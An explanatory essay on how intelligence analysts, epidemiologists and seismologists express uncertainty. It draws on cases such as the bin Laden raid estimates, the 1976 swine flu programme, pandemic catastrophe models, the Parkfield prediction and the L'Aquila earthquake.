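Readers cannot tell from a probability alone how much evidence supports it. An analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election after studying the race rigorously, or because the analyst has no idea who will win. Agencies therefore also report analytic confidence, a rating of how good the basis for a judgment is. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, how thoroughly they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is.

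Readers easily confuse confidence with likelihood. "We have low confidence that the country will attack" sounds as if an attack is unlikely, but the writer may think one is likely based on a single doubtful source. ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. This prevents the most confusing sentences but doesn't clarify how a decision maker should interpret the confidence rating.

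Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish three things "confidence" could mean: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, or how much the estimate might change with more information. An estimate can rate high on one of these and low on another. In 2007, the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a reactor in the Syrian desert was certainly part of a weapons programme, but that he could report this only with low confidence because his analysts could not find the programme's other parts. Bush had said he would strike first only against an imminent threat, and he decided against an attack. Waiting also carried little risk, since the reactor was years from producing material for a bomb and the agencies could keep watching it.

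By early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but officials disagreed about how likely this was. When President Obama asked his advisers for the odds, the leader of the CIA team said 95%, deputy director Michael Morell said 60%, most of the others were near 80%, and a few went as low as 30% or 40%. Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and concluded that the odds were about even.

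Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that Obama could have combined the estimates. If 40% and 80% are equally believable, the figure to act on is their average, 60%, as with the two possible jars of marbles. Any other figure favours one of the estimates. To get 50%, a president would have to give the lower estimate three times the weight of the higher one. In an interview carried by WUSF (2014), a public radio station, Friedman said that Obama had in effect given the most weight to the least credible estimates. Friedman would have given the president a single weighted average, with a separate statement of confidence.

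*The Point Of Probabilities*, an extract on the economist John Kay's website, rejects this account and says Obama meant that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not that the probability was 50%. Obama's complaint about the probabilities themselves supports this reading. Still, he had to decide whether the chance of finding bin Laden justified the danger to the soldiers, and he would presumably have decided differently if that chance were 5% rather than 95%.

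An average would also have hidden the reason for the disagreement. When Obama asked about the gap, Morell explained that the counterterrorism officers trusted their methods after a run of successes, while his own work on the mistaken Iraq assessments had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. In 2014 Friedman and Zeckhauser thought it made no sense to give a president a range of estimates. In their 2017 article, they considered the range useful because it prompts questions such as Obama's.

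The timing seems to have depended on confidence in the third sense, how much the estimate might still change. When officials first told Obama about the compound in autumn 2010, he asked them to collect more information. By spring they had no practical way left to do so, and each week of delay gave the occupants another chance to notice the surveillance or leave. Waiting was no longer worthwhile, even though the quality of the evidence and the spread of opinion had changed little.

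Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials can use these distinctions. They gave 223 military officers and civilian officials at the National War College in Washington three hypothetical decisions, about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. In the rescue, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a compound at either 60% or 75%, chosen at random. The description also varied at random in whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether further investigation could change their view. Each of these three factors affected how the officials judged the decisions. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online, without special training, could also distinguish the three factors when making political forecasts. However, the officials were told about each factor explicitly, while a real report may offer only "moderate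 confidence".

### A 50% chance at Kherson

In autumn 2022, Ukrainian forces were closing in on Russian troops around Kherson, on the west bank of the Dnipro. American intelligence reportedly estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if Ukraine encircled the troops. In November the Russians withdrew across the river without being encircled.

This was a conditional probability, which can be useful to officials because they may be able to influence the condition. If they thought encirclement had a 20% chance, the chance of encirclement leading to nuclear use would be 10%, and halving the first would halve the second. Officials who believed the Kherson figure had a strong reason to warn Moscow and to consider how fast they wanted the Russian position to collapse.

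Nobody can score the estimate, because it applied only if Russia's troops were encircled, and they escaped. Even if they had been encircled, the outcome would have revealed little about the estimate's accuracy, since a 50% forecast has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. A scorer would need a long series of such estimates whose conditions came true. If governments heed the most alarming estimates and avoid the conditions, those estimates will be the hardest to test.

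The figure also shows why a number needs a statement of confidence beside it. "Fifty per cent" could have meant that the analysts had good intelligence about Russian plans and judged the odds to be even, or that they had no idea. The official American phrase, "roughly even chance", would have been just as ambiguous.

### False precision and anchoring

An official reason for preferring words, given in the British guidance, is that most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% could make them look more precise than they are. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that a subjective probability measures a belief rather than the world. Morell's 60%, for example, was an accurate report of what he thought.

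Forecasts with known outcomes can show whether the extra precision contains any information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them to match the official phrases made them less accurate.

Rounding a single forecast to the middle of its band worsens its accuracy score only slightly. If the original probability is right, the expected Brier score worsens by the square of the change. The widest American bands span 25 points, so the loss is at most 0.125 squared, or about 0.016. Reporting a one-in-100,000 danger as 3%, the middle of the lowest band, worsens the score by only 0.0009, although it overstates the danger by a factor of 3,000. Accuracy scores can therefore show that rounding does some harm to ordinary forecasts, but they barely reflect the harm it does to forecasts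 of very rare events.

Another objection is that people anchor on numbers. Once a senior official has said 80%, others may drift towards it. Keeping estimates private, as in the Carnegie Endowment's workshops, prevents this and would work equally well for words. Words can cause a similar problem, as when Kent's board hid its disagreement from itself by settling early on a vague phrase.

Some anchoring is desirable, if the anchor is a base rate. In *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, a paper from the Methodology Lab of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, Jackisch (2026) proposes that analysts start from how often similar cases have turned out a certain way. They then move towards their own judgment of the case, going further the more confidence the evidence deserves. As a simple illustration, if the base rate is 10%, the analyst's own judgment is 50%, and the evidence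 justifies going a quarter of the way, the estimate is 20%. The confidence rating thus determines how far the estimate moves from the base rate, and the customer gets a single number. But the method requires a set of similar cases, which an unprecedented disaster does not have.

### Blame and misreading

Numbers also expose analysts to blame. Kent thought his colleagues used phrases like "serious possibility" partly to avoid responsibility, and ICD 203 now tells analysts not to dodge difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. How much blame they face depends on how their superiors judge them. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) draws on 379 declassified American estimates and criticizes the common idea that an analyst should have a high "batting average", or share of correct calls.

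In their example, an analyst in 2012 thinks Syria's president has a 60% chance of surviving the year. She earns points equal to the probability she gave to whatever happens. If she reports 60%, she can expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52 points. If she says he is certain to survive, she can expect 0.6, so she does better by hiding her doubts. Under the same rule, an analyst of rare disasters could reach a nearly perfect average by always predicting that nothing will happen. The Brier score, where lower is better, removes the incentive to hide doubts, because she can expect 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.40 for claiming certainty.

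Intelligence agencies also fear that leaders will misread a number, but leaders misread words too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners agreed among themselves that the chance of success was about 30%, as Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in a report that the plan had "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote it, had expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

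Surveys suggest that the problem went beyond one unlucky phrase. In the 1960s, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* surveyed intelligence and policy officials about 41 expressions. They largely agreed on what "probable" and a few equivalents meant, but not on "possible", and policy offices tended to read lower odds into the phrases than the analysts did, as happened with the Yugoslav estimate. Readers' interpretations also depend on context, including how bad the event would be, which is a problem for anyone writing about catastrophes. Kent noticed that "improbable" sounds too reassuring for a 30% chance of something important.

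An official scale reduces the confusion only if readers know and apply it. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2023) compared words, numbers, and the two together in an experiment with 1,202 people. Readers came closer to the intended meaning with numbers than with words alone, and adding words to the numbers didn't help further.

Better words would help too. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from what people understand by each term, instead of assigning ranges by committee. Readers understood these scales better than the official ones then used by the US National Intelligence Council and Britain's Defence Intelligence. An agency that insists on words could therefore be misunderstood less than it is now. According to current British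 guidance, its ranges follow academic research on what an average reader takes the terms to mean.

Critics of numerical estimates worry that a percentage will make guesswork look solid and encourage leaders to gamble. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this in survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those who received words, and more interested in gathering further information. The decisions were hypothetical, and greater caution is not always better, especially when delay is dangerous, but the result is evidence against the claim that numbers make leaders reckless.

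In the same experiments, participants who had to estimate probabilities themselves became more overconfident when they gave numbers, particularly if they were among the least accurate. Numbers may therefore help the officials who read intelligence but harm the judgment of some of the analysts who write it. The researchers thought training might correct this, and later evidence is encouraging. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments of uncertainty. Since such short training can help, overconfidence seems a weak reason to avoid asking analysts for percentages, though it is a reason to train them first.

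## Why do epidemiologists hesitate to give odds on the next pandemic?

Epidemiologists, unlike most intelligence analysts, routinely publish numbers. Once a disease is spreading, they estimate how fast cases are growing and how many people will be hospitalized or die. During COVID-19, research teams published new forecasts of deaths every week, although forecasts were less accurate for dates further ahead. Far fewer epidemiologists have estimated how likely a new pandemic is to begin next year.

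Forecasting a current outbreak and estimating the odds of the next pandemic rely on different evidence. During an outbreak, epidemiologists get new case counts every day. A pandemic usually begins when an animal virus infects a person and then spreads easily among people. That has happened only a few times in the past century, and daily counts of existing diseases are little help in predicting when it will happen again.

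### How a model projects an outbreak

The simplest transmission model sorts a population into people who can still catch the disease, people who have it, and people who have recovered or died. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If R is 1.5, 100 cases lead to 150 new ones, then 225, and about 5,800 in the tenth round. With three days between rounds, that takes a month.

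Growth slows as more people become immune. At an R of 1.5, new infections peak when a third of the population has caught the disease, because each case then infects only one other person on average. The share of the population that eventually catches it, z, satisfies this equation:

z = 1 − exp(−R × z)

If R, the average number of people each early case infects, is 1.5, then z, the share of the population eventually infected, is 58%. To project the toll, the modeller multiplies z by the share of infected people who fall ill, go to hospital or die.

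If people cut their contacts by a fifth, R falls to 1.2, the tenth round brings only about 620 new cases, and the final share drops to 31%. The model can't predict whether people will do this, and a frightening projection may itself lead them to. Modellers therefore call many of their results scenarios, because they describe what would happen if behaviour, the virus and the supply of vaccine followed stated assumptions. Scenarios are very hard to score because one can be sound even if it doesn't come true.

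### Up to 90,000 deaths

In April 2009 a new flu virus, soon known as swine flu, appeared in Mexico and spread around the world. That August the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside scientists, considered what the virus might do in the United States in the autumn. *Report to the President on U.S. Preparations for 2009-H1N1 Influenza* (2009) described a "plausible scenario" in which 30–50% of Americans caught the virus. In the simplest model, this means each early case infects about 1.2 to 1.4 other people. Under the scenario, 60–120 million people would fall ill and 30,000–90,000 would die. Ordinary flu killed 30,000–40,000 Americans a year, but most of them were over 65, while swine flu was killing mainly children and younger adults.

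PCAST called this "a planning scenario, not a prediction", but the top figure made the headlines. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) spent the next few days playing it down. Its director, Thomas Frieden, said the country would probably not see such a toll unless the virus changed, according to CBS News' *CDC Distances Itself from Flu Gloom*. His colleague Anne Schuchat said in DeNoon's *90,000 Swine Flu Deaths?* that it was not necessarily the most likely scenario but "one we must plan for". The CDC would not say what toll it did expect because "we just don't know", according to a spokesman quoted in CIDRAP News' *CDC offers perspective on White House flu severity scenario* (2009).

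The same spokesman wrongly described the scenario as a worst case. PCAST thought that between 0.05% and 0.2% of people with symptoms might die, which would mean up to 240,000 deaths if 120 million people had symptoms. It also recommended planning for a more severe scenario, and noted that the British government's "reasonable worst case" assumed three times as many deaths per person. Because the scenario had no probability attached, even the agency's own staff could mistake a middling scenario for an extreme one.

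The scenario was still useful. It put the peak of infections in mid-October, just as the main supply of vaccine was due, so most people would have become immune too late. PCAST therefore urged the government to have vaccine for up to 40 million people ready by mid-September. People could see the timing problem without knowing how likely the scenario was, but deciding how much to spend on fixing it was harder because that depended on the odds.

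Some of the scientists were willing to be more definite in conversation. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had helped prepare the report, said that if he had to bet on the most likely number of deaths, it would be lower than 90,000, according to a *New York Times* article quoted by Discover magazine. A few months later, with far more data, he and his colleagues projected 6,000 to 45,000 deaths, and probably 10,000 to 15,000, according to a commentary by CEI, a Washington think tank that mocked the earlier scenario. The CDC eventually estimated about 12,500.

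### From 2% to "will"

Harvey Fineberg, a physician who sat on PCAST's swine flu working group, had studied an earlier swine flu scare. In 1977 the US health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked him and the political scientist Richard Neustadt to find out how the government had decided to vaccinate the whole country against a pandemic that never arrived. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Neustadt and Fineberg reconstructed the decision from files and interviews.

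In early 1976, an army recruit with flu at Fort Dix, New Jersey, refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the CDC's laboratory found swine flu in samples from him and three other recruits. Blood tests later suggested that as many as 500 men at the camp had caught it. Experts believed a virus of this type had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies against it. By March, however, investigators had not found the virus spreading between people anywhere else in the world.

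When the CDC's outside vaccine advisers met on 10 March, they agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, and one influenza specialist, Edwin Kilbourne, thought it very likely, but nobody stated a figure at the meeting. Within five days, their judgment had changed drastically as it passed up through the government.

| Date in March 1976 | Who | Judgment |
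|---|---|---|
| 10 | Most of the CDC's advisers, privately | 2–20% chance of a pandemic |
| 13 | David Sencer, director of the CDC, in a memo to the health secretary | A "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15 | James Dickson, a senior health official, when the secretary asked for the probability | "Unknown" |
| 15 | David Mathews, the health secretary, in a note to the budget director | There "will" be a major epidemic, projected to kill a million Americans |

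Mathews later explained that "unknown" had to mean more than zero, and that this was enough to justify action. He had also merged the question of whether the virus would spread with the question of whether it would be as deadly as the 1918 flu. The advisers' figures were mostly about spread, and few advisers expected the virus to be that deadly. If it had a 2% chance of spreading, and a 2% chance of being that severe if it spread, the chance of another 1918 was one in 2,500.

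The advisers gave Neustadt and Fineberg their figures after the pandemic had failed to appear, so hindsight may have lowered them. But a few weeks after the meeting, some of the same experts had given anonymous estimates to Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976), who worked out the economics of vaccination using a 10% chance of an epidemic.

President Ford announced the programme that month, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccinations began on 1 October and stopped on 16 December, after doctors reported that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and is occasionally fatal. By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, but swine flu never spread.

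A number might not have stopped the programme. Schoenbaum and colleagues estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion. A 2% chance of losing $6 billion, the bottom of the advisers' range, has an expected cost of $120 million, slightly less than Congress provided. The programme would therefore have looked like a poor bargain even if the vaccine had prevented every loss. At 20%, the top of the range, the expected cost is $1.2 billion, and on the same assumption the programme would have looked like an excellent bargain. Mathews also doubted that a politician could tell voters, after a disaster, that he had done nothing because the chance was only 2% or 5%.

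A probability estimate might have changed the design of the programme. Sencer's memo combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to give it to everyone. Manufacturers needed an answer within two weeks so they could secure the eggs in which they grow flu vaccine, but vaccination could have waited. At the March meeting one adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at what point the government should switch from preparing to vaccinate to stockpiling the vaccine, but the committee never answered him. Sencer's staff had already rejected stockpiling, arguing that air travellers could spread the virus across the country before people became immune. This was a serious argument, but it was much stronger for someone who expected a pandemic than for someone who gave it a 2% chance.

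### Advice to a health secretary

Neustadt and Fineberg thought that "nothing beats an exercise in probability" for sharpening assumptions. If two experts give different figures, each has to explain why, and they soon discover whether they disagree about how far a virus will spread or how deadly it will be.

Neustadt and Fineberg nevertheless advised Califano not to demand numbers from doctors. The scientists who had given anonymous estimates had disliked doing it. They considered it unprofessional to express a judgment they could not call scientific, especially in front of laymen, who might misunderstand. Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud of having refused to give the secretary and the president a figure. Neustadt and Fineberg expected the two men's successors to be just as reluctant, and thought that a secretary who insisted would mainly offend them.

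They proposed a version of Alexander's question instead. A secretary should ask the experts what evidence would make them change course, and what they would do then. In 1976, for example, the government could have made the vaccine and announced that it would start vaccinating if there was a second outbreak of a given size. Doctors can answer such a question from their knowledge of the disease, and the answer gives officials a reason to reconsider if the evidence doesn't appear. Ford had no such reason as long as his advisers told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability unknown.

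PCAST followed similar advice in 2009, when it listed signs that should trigger a change of plan, such as a rise in the share of hospital patients who needed intensive care. Setting such triggers still requires some sense of the odds, because planners have to weigh the harm of acting on a false alarm against the harm of waiting too long, and consider how likely each is.

### Simulating next year 100,000 times

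Published annual odds of a pandemic have come mostly from outside traditional public health. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues point out in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* that the major textbooks on infectious disease do not explain how to estimate the risk of rare, severe epidemics. Interdisciplinary teams and private companies developed the methods and had little contact with public health researchers. Doctors' reluctance to give odds is therefore partly due to their training.

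Madhav and colleagues adapted the catastrophe models that insurers use for storms and earthquakes. Their computer simulations generate outbreaks of flu and new coronaviruses, and draw each virus's features, such as how easily it spreads, from ranges based on past evidence. The simulations then follow each outbreak around the world, allowing for travel, medical care and attempts to control it. Together they produce a catalogue of 100,000 versions of next year. If a pandemic that kills at least 10 million people starts in 4,200 of those versions, the estimated chance of a pandemic at least that deadly starting in a given year, called the exceedance probability, is 4.2%.

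| Deaths worldwide, at least | Chance in one year | Chance in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6.3% | 80% |
| 10 million | 4.2% | 66% |
| 25 million | 2.6% | 48% |
| 100 million | 0.6% | 14% |

The best-known result, which first appeared in a 2023 working paper, is that a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 has a 2–3% chance of starting in any year. This is lower than the table implies. Madhav and colleagues cite 6.5 million reported COVID deaths by the end of 2022, and their simulations give a toll of that size a chance of nearly 5%. Adding unreported deaths, which the simulations include, narrows the gap, but the researchers' own figure of 11–12 million direct deaths in 2020 and 2021 still corresponds to about 4%. A chance of 2–3% matches a pandemic that kills roughly 22 to 35 million people. Judged by the simulations, the 2–3% figure probably understates the risk of another pandemic as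 deadly as COVID.

Another reason the researchers regard their estimates as a lower bound is that they left out laboratory accidents, biological attacks and diseases that nobody yet knows about, a category that once included HIV. Their published margins of error cover only the chance variation between samples of simulated years. Running the model another 100,000 times will not reveal any errors in how it represents the response of governments and the public to a severe pandemic.

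### Four centuries of epidemics

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) relies on history. It uses a record of large epidemics over four centuries and measures each one's intensity as deaths divided by world population and by the epidemic's duration. It then fits a statistical curve to the intensities and combines it with the rate at which new epidemics appeared. This approach needs no assumptions about how viruses travel or how people react, but it does assume that past epidemics are a fair guide to future ones.

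It is difficult to choose which historical period to base the odds on. In an earlier conference abstract, Marani and colleagues put the chance of an epidemic as intense as that of 1918 at 0.27% to 1.75% a year, depending on which part of the period since 1600 they used to calculate the rate. Over a century, that amounts to a 24% to 83% chance of at least one such epidemic. They also estimated that environmental change, which brings people into contact with more animal viruses, could raise the yearly chance of extreme epidemics up to threefold in the coming decades.

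For a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, their analysis gives roughly 2% a year, close to the main estimate from the simulations. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because one team measured scale by total deaths and the other by deaths per head per year, and because the simulations take many of their starting values from the same history. Madhav and colleagues distrust estimates fitted only to historical data, since old records miss many deaths and a short list of disasters seldom includes the worst that could happen. Simulations can add the missing disasters, but the frequency of those disasters then depends on the modeller's assumptions.

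### The fat-tail objection

Some statisticians think that pandemics defeat ordinary forecasting altogether. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, examined 72 epidemics since 429 BC that had each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million, because a few enormous epidemics dominated the total. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. The chance of a toll above x shrinks only as a power of x:

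P(toll > x) ∝ x^(−1/ξ)

The larger ξ is, the more slowly the chance of an epidemic falls as its death toll rises. Cirillo and Taleb estimated ξ at 1.62, so at very high death tolls, an epidemic ten times as deadly is still about a quarter as likely. Whenever ξ is 1 or more, the formula gives an infinite average death toll. Epidemics cannot kill more people than exist, so Cirillo and Taleb adjusted for that limit and got an average of about 7 million deaths per epidemic, well above the recorded average of 4.9 million.

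Taleb and his collaborators conclude that governments should never base precautions on the average result of a transmission model or on a single estimate. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) adds that forecasters and critics who argued over single predictions for COVID-19 were both wrong. They cite the Netherlands as a model of good practice, because engineers there studied the highest sea levels, not the average, to decide how high to build the dykes.

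The data may not support Cirillo and Taleb's claim that epidemic deaths have no finite average. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that distributions without fat tails could fit them equally well. Cirillo and Taleb's standard error for ξ, which measures how fat the tail is, is 0.52. A rough 95% interval therefore runs from 0.6 to 2.6, and the average is finite for values below 1.

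Even if the tail is as fat as they believe, the objection applies to some numbers much more than others. Madhav and colleagues estimate that respiratory pandemics kill 2.5 million people a year on average, and 68% of those deaths come from the 1.4% of simulated outbreaks that kill more than 50 million. That average therefore depends mostly on the events with the least evidence behind them. The chance of exceeding 10 million deaths is more robust, because it stays the same whether the worst pandemics kill 100 million or a billion. Fat tails are a reason to give odds for several sizes of pandemic rather than to give none.

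### How agencies rate bird flu

Agencies that monitor particular viruses still mostly use categories and scores. H5N1, a bird flu virus that reached American dairy cattle in 2024, has infected people who work with animals but has not spread widely between people. In July 2025 the World Health Organization and its two partner agencies for food and animal health rated the risk as low for the general public and low to moderate for people exposed through their work. Neither phrase has an official range of percentages, so readers have to guess the odds, as they did with Sherman Kent's "serious possibility". Readers could also easily mistake "low", which describes the danger from the virus as it is now, for the chance that the virus will change and start a pandemic.

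Experts use the CDC's Influenza Risk Assessment Tool to score a virus on ten properties, such as how well it attaches to human cells and whether it spreads between laboratory animals. The tool combines these into two scores from 1 to 10, one for the virus's potential to start spreading between people and one for the harm that would follow. H5N1 viruses from the American outbreak have scored as moderate. The CDC describes the tool as a way to evaluate viruses, not to predict pandemics, and a score of 6 does not mean a 60% chance. The scores help officials decide which viruses to prepare vaccines against first, and for that they need only a ranking, not the probability of a pandemic.

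The 2023 edition of Britain's National Risk Register put the chance of a pandemic within five years at 5–25%. If the risk is constant, that is about 1–6% a year, a range that easily includes both the simulated and the historical estimates. The figure covers any new pandemic, not H5N1 specifically, so a health minister cannot use it to judge whether H5N1 has become more dangerous since last year.

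## Why do seismologists publish probabilities but refuse to predict?

Seismologists publish the kind of long-term probabilities that most epidemiologists avoid, but they won't say when the next great earthquake will strike. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), the report of an international commission appointed by Italy, distinguishes predictions from forecasts. A prediction states that an earthquake of a given size will, or will not, strike a given area within a given time. A forecast gives that earthquake a probability greater than 0 and less than 1.

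To predict reliably, seismologists would need a precursor, a signal that appears before large earthquakes and seldom at other times. They have looked for one in ground strain, seismic wave speeds, radon gas, groundwater levels and animal behaviour. The commission reviewed this work and found that it had not yet produced a successful method of short-term earthquake prediction.

A forecaster can turn a probability into a prediction by raising an alarm whenever it passes some threshold. But suppose the chance of a large earthquake never rises above 0.5% on any day. A threshold just below 0.5% would produce about 199 false alarms for every success, and a threshold above 0.5% would miss every earthquake. Reporting the 0.5% gives people more information than either alarm would.

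### Waiting at Parkfield

Parkfield, a small Californian town on the San Andreas fault, looked like the best place to attempt a prediction. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. In 1985 the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council approved its first earthquake prediction. The seismologists Bakun and Lindh were 95% confident that an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 to 6 would strike near Parkfield before 1993 (Michael and Langbein, 1993, *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*). Although it was called a prediction, the 95% makes it a forecast by the commission's later definition.

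Researchers eventually had 28 networks of instruments around Parkfield, partly in the hope of detecting a precursor, and officials set up an alert system. LibreTexts' *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)* notes that a false alarm there would not disrupt society the way one in San Francisco or Los Angeles would. The expected earthquake, of magnitude 6, did not strike until September 2004, more than 11 years after the deadline.

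Long before then, Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, had objected to how the forecasters calculated the 95%. They used a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance that the earthquake comes before the interval starts and a 2.5% chance that it comes after the interval ends. But by 1985 they knew that it had not come early. Savage argued for a one-sided interval with the whole 5% at the late end, which ended in October 1991.

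His larger complaint was that the forecasters had left out the 1934 earthquake because it didn't fit the pattern. It came 12 years after the previous earthquake and 32 years before the next. Without it, the 44 years from 1922 to 1966 look like two ordinary gaps of 22 years. Much of the regularity behind the 95% therefore came from the choice of data.

A forecaster who ignored the pattern and assumed that these earthquakes strike at random, every 22 years on average, would have given about a 30% chance of at least one between 1985 and 1993, and about a 60% chance between 1985 and late 2004. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, likewise found that chance alone made an earthquake like the one in 2004 reasonably probable. They deny that it fulfilled the prediction even belatedly, because it also differed in character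 from the earthquake Bakun and Lindh described.

Bakun and Lindh assumed that a stretch of fault keeps producing much the same "characteristic" earthquake. Jackson and Kagan report that this idea has failed comprehensive tests, yet official hazard calculations still used modified versions of it. These are harder to prove wrong because they have more adjustable parameters.

### Japan plans for a prediction

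In 1976 the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi warned of a great earthquake in the Tokai region, southwest of Tokyo. Two years later, Japan's parliament passed a law on emergency measures that relied on scientists predicting the earthquake. Nobuo Fukuwa, an earthquake engineer, recounts this history in the Seismological Society of Japan's *地震学的視点で捉える南海トラフ地震の臨時情報と防災対策のこれから* (2026), a collection of papers on earthquake advisories. He remembers watching film of a drill in which seismologists rushed to the meteorological agency in police cars.

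Nobody predicted the Kobe earthquake of 1995, which destroyed many old wooden houses. The Japanese government then set up the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion and shifted its efforts from prediction towards estimating long-term probabilities. The 1978 arrangements remained in place for about 40 years, until a working group concluded that nobody could predict an earthquake as accurately as they required.

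Under a system in place since 2019, officials instead issue advisories when something unusual happens along the Nankai Trough. They issued the first in August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu. They explained that it was not a forecast and that the chance of a great earthquake was only slightly higher than usual, but the advisory initially caused confusion, according to The Japan Times (2024). Fukuwa, who helped design the system, values the advisories largely as a reminder to prepare. Ishibashi, whose warning led to the 1978 law, now wants to abolish them and strengthen preparations nationwide.

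### From a fault to a building code

An engineer designing a building needs to know how much shaking it is likely to experience over its lifetime, which may be 50 years or more, but doesn't need to know the date of the next earthquake. Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates that shaking.

Analysts first list the faults and zones that could shake the site, then estimate how often each produces a damaging earthquake. For a well-studied fault, they can divide the slip in a typical earthquake by the rate at which the plates load the fault. In an example from the US Geological Survey's *Calculating the Earthquake Odds*, a fault that gains an inch of strain a year and releases 100 inches at a time has an earthquake every 100 years on average.

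Elsewhere, analysts count small earthquakes and extrapolate with a rule named after the seismologists Gutenberg and Richter:

log10 N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes larger than magnitude M, a reflects how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. Each step up in magnitude therefore makes earthquakes about ten times rarer, and an active region has roughly 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 for every one of magnitude 6. The rule must break down at some maximum size, because faults are finite, but that maximum is hard to estimate. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版）の一部改訂について* (2025) acknowledges that Japan's official assessments had left out earthquakes as large as the magnitude 9.0 earthquake that struck off the country's northeastern coast in March 2011.

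Seismologists next estimate the chance that shaking at the site exceeds a given level if a particular source ruptures. This conditional probability depends mainly on the earthquake's size and its distance from the site. Multiplying it by the source's yearly rate of rupture, then adding across all sources, gives the yearly rate of shaking above that level.

A town might sit beside a small fault that ruptures every 500 years on average, and far from an ocean trench that ruptures every 100 years. Engineers measure shaking as a percentage of the acceleration due to gravity.

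| Shaking above | Chance if the local fault ruptures | Chance if the trench ruptures | Yearly rate from both | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of gravity | 90% | 30% | 0.48% | 21% |
| 20% of gravity | 60% | 5% | 0.17% | 8% |
| 40% of gravity | 20% | 0.5% | 0.045% | 2% |

Plotting the last column against the first gives the town's hazard curve, which shows how likely shaking is to exceed each level. Officials then choose a probability, and the building code requires new buildings to withstand the matching level. If they choose 10% in 50 years, as on Italy's national map, the town's level is a little under 20% of gravity. Officials can't read from the curve whether 10% is safe enough, because that is a decision about money and lives.

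This method can identify a dangerous area even when analysts know little about its individual faults. Italy's 2004 map ranked the area around L'Aquila, a city in the central Apennines, among the most dangerous in the country. The fault that ruptured there five years later was missing from the national database of earthquake sources because geologists had mapped it only roughly.

### L'Aquila

In January 2009, small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila. Residents felt several of them, and some schools evacuated. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, added to the worry by predicting earthquakes from radon measurements. According to Jordan and colleagues, at least two of his predictions were false alarms.

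On 31 March, the day after an earthquake of magnitude 4.1, the civil protection department convened the government's advisory commission on major risks. The experts concluded that there was no reason to call a series of small earthquakes "a sure precursor of a strong event". They were correct, but they were rejecting a prediction that no serious scientist was making. Residents needed to know whether the chance of a strong earthquake had risen, and by how much.

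Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, went much further in a television interview recorded before the meeting. He said scientists had told him there was no danger because the small earthquakes were discharging energy, and he agreed with the interviewer that people could relax with a glass of wine.

His reasoning was backwards. Earthquakes cluster in time and space, so a burst of small ones makes a large one more likely for a while. Small earthquakes also release very little energy. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about 2,000 times as much as a magnitude 4.1.

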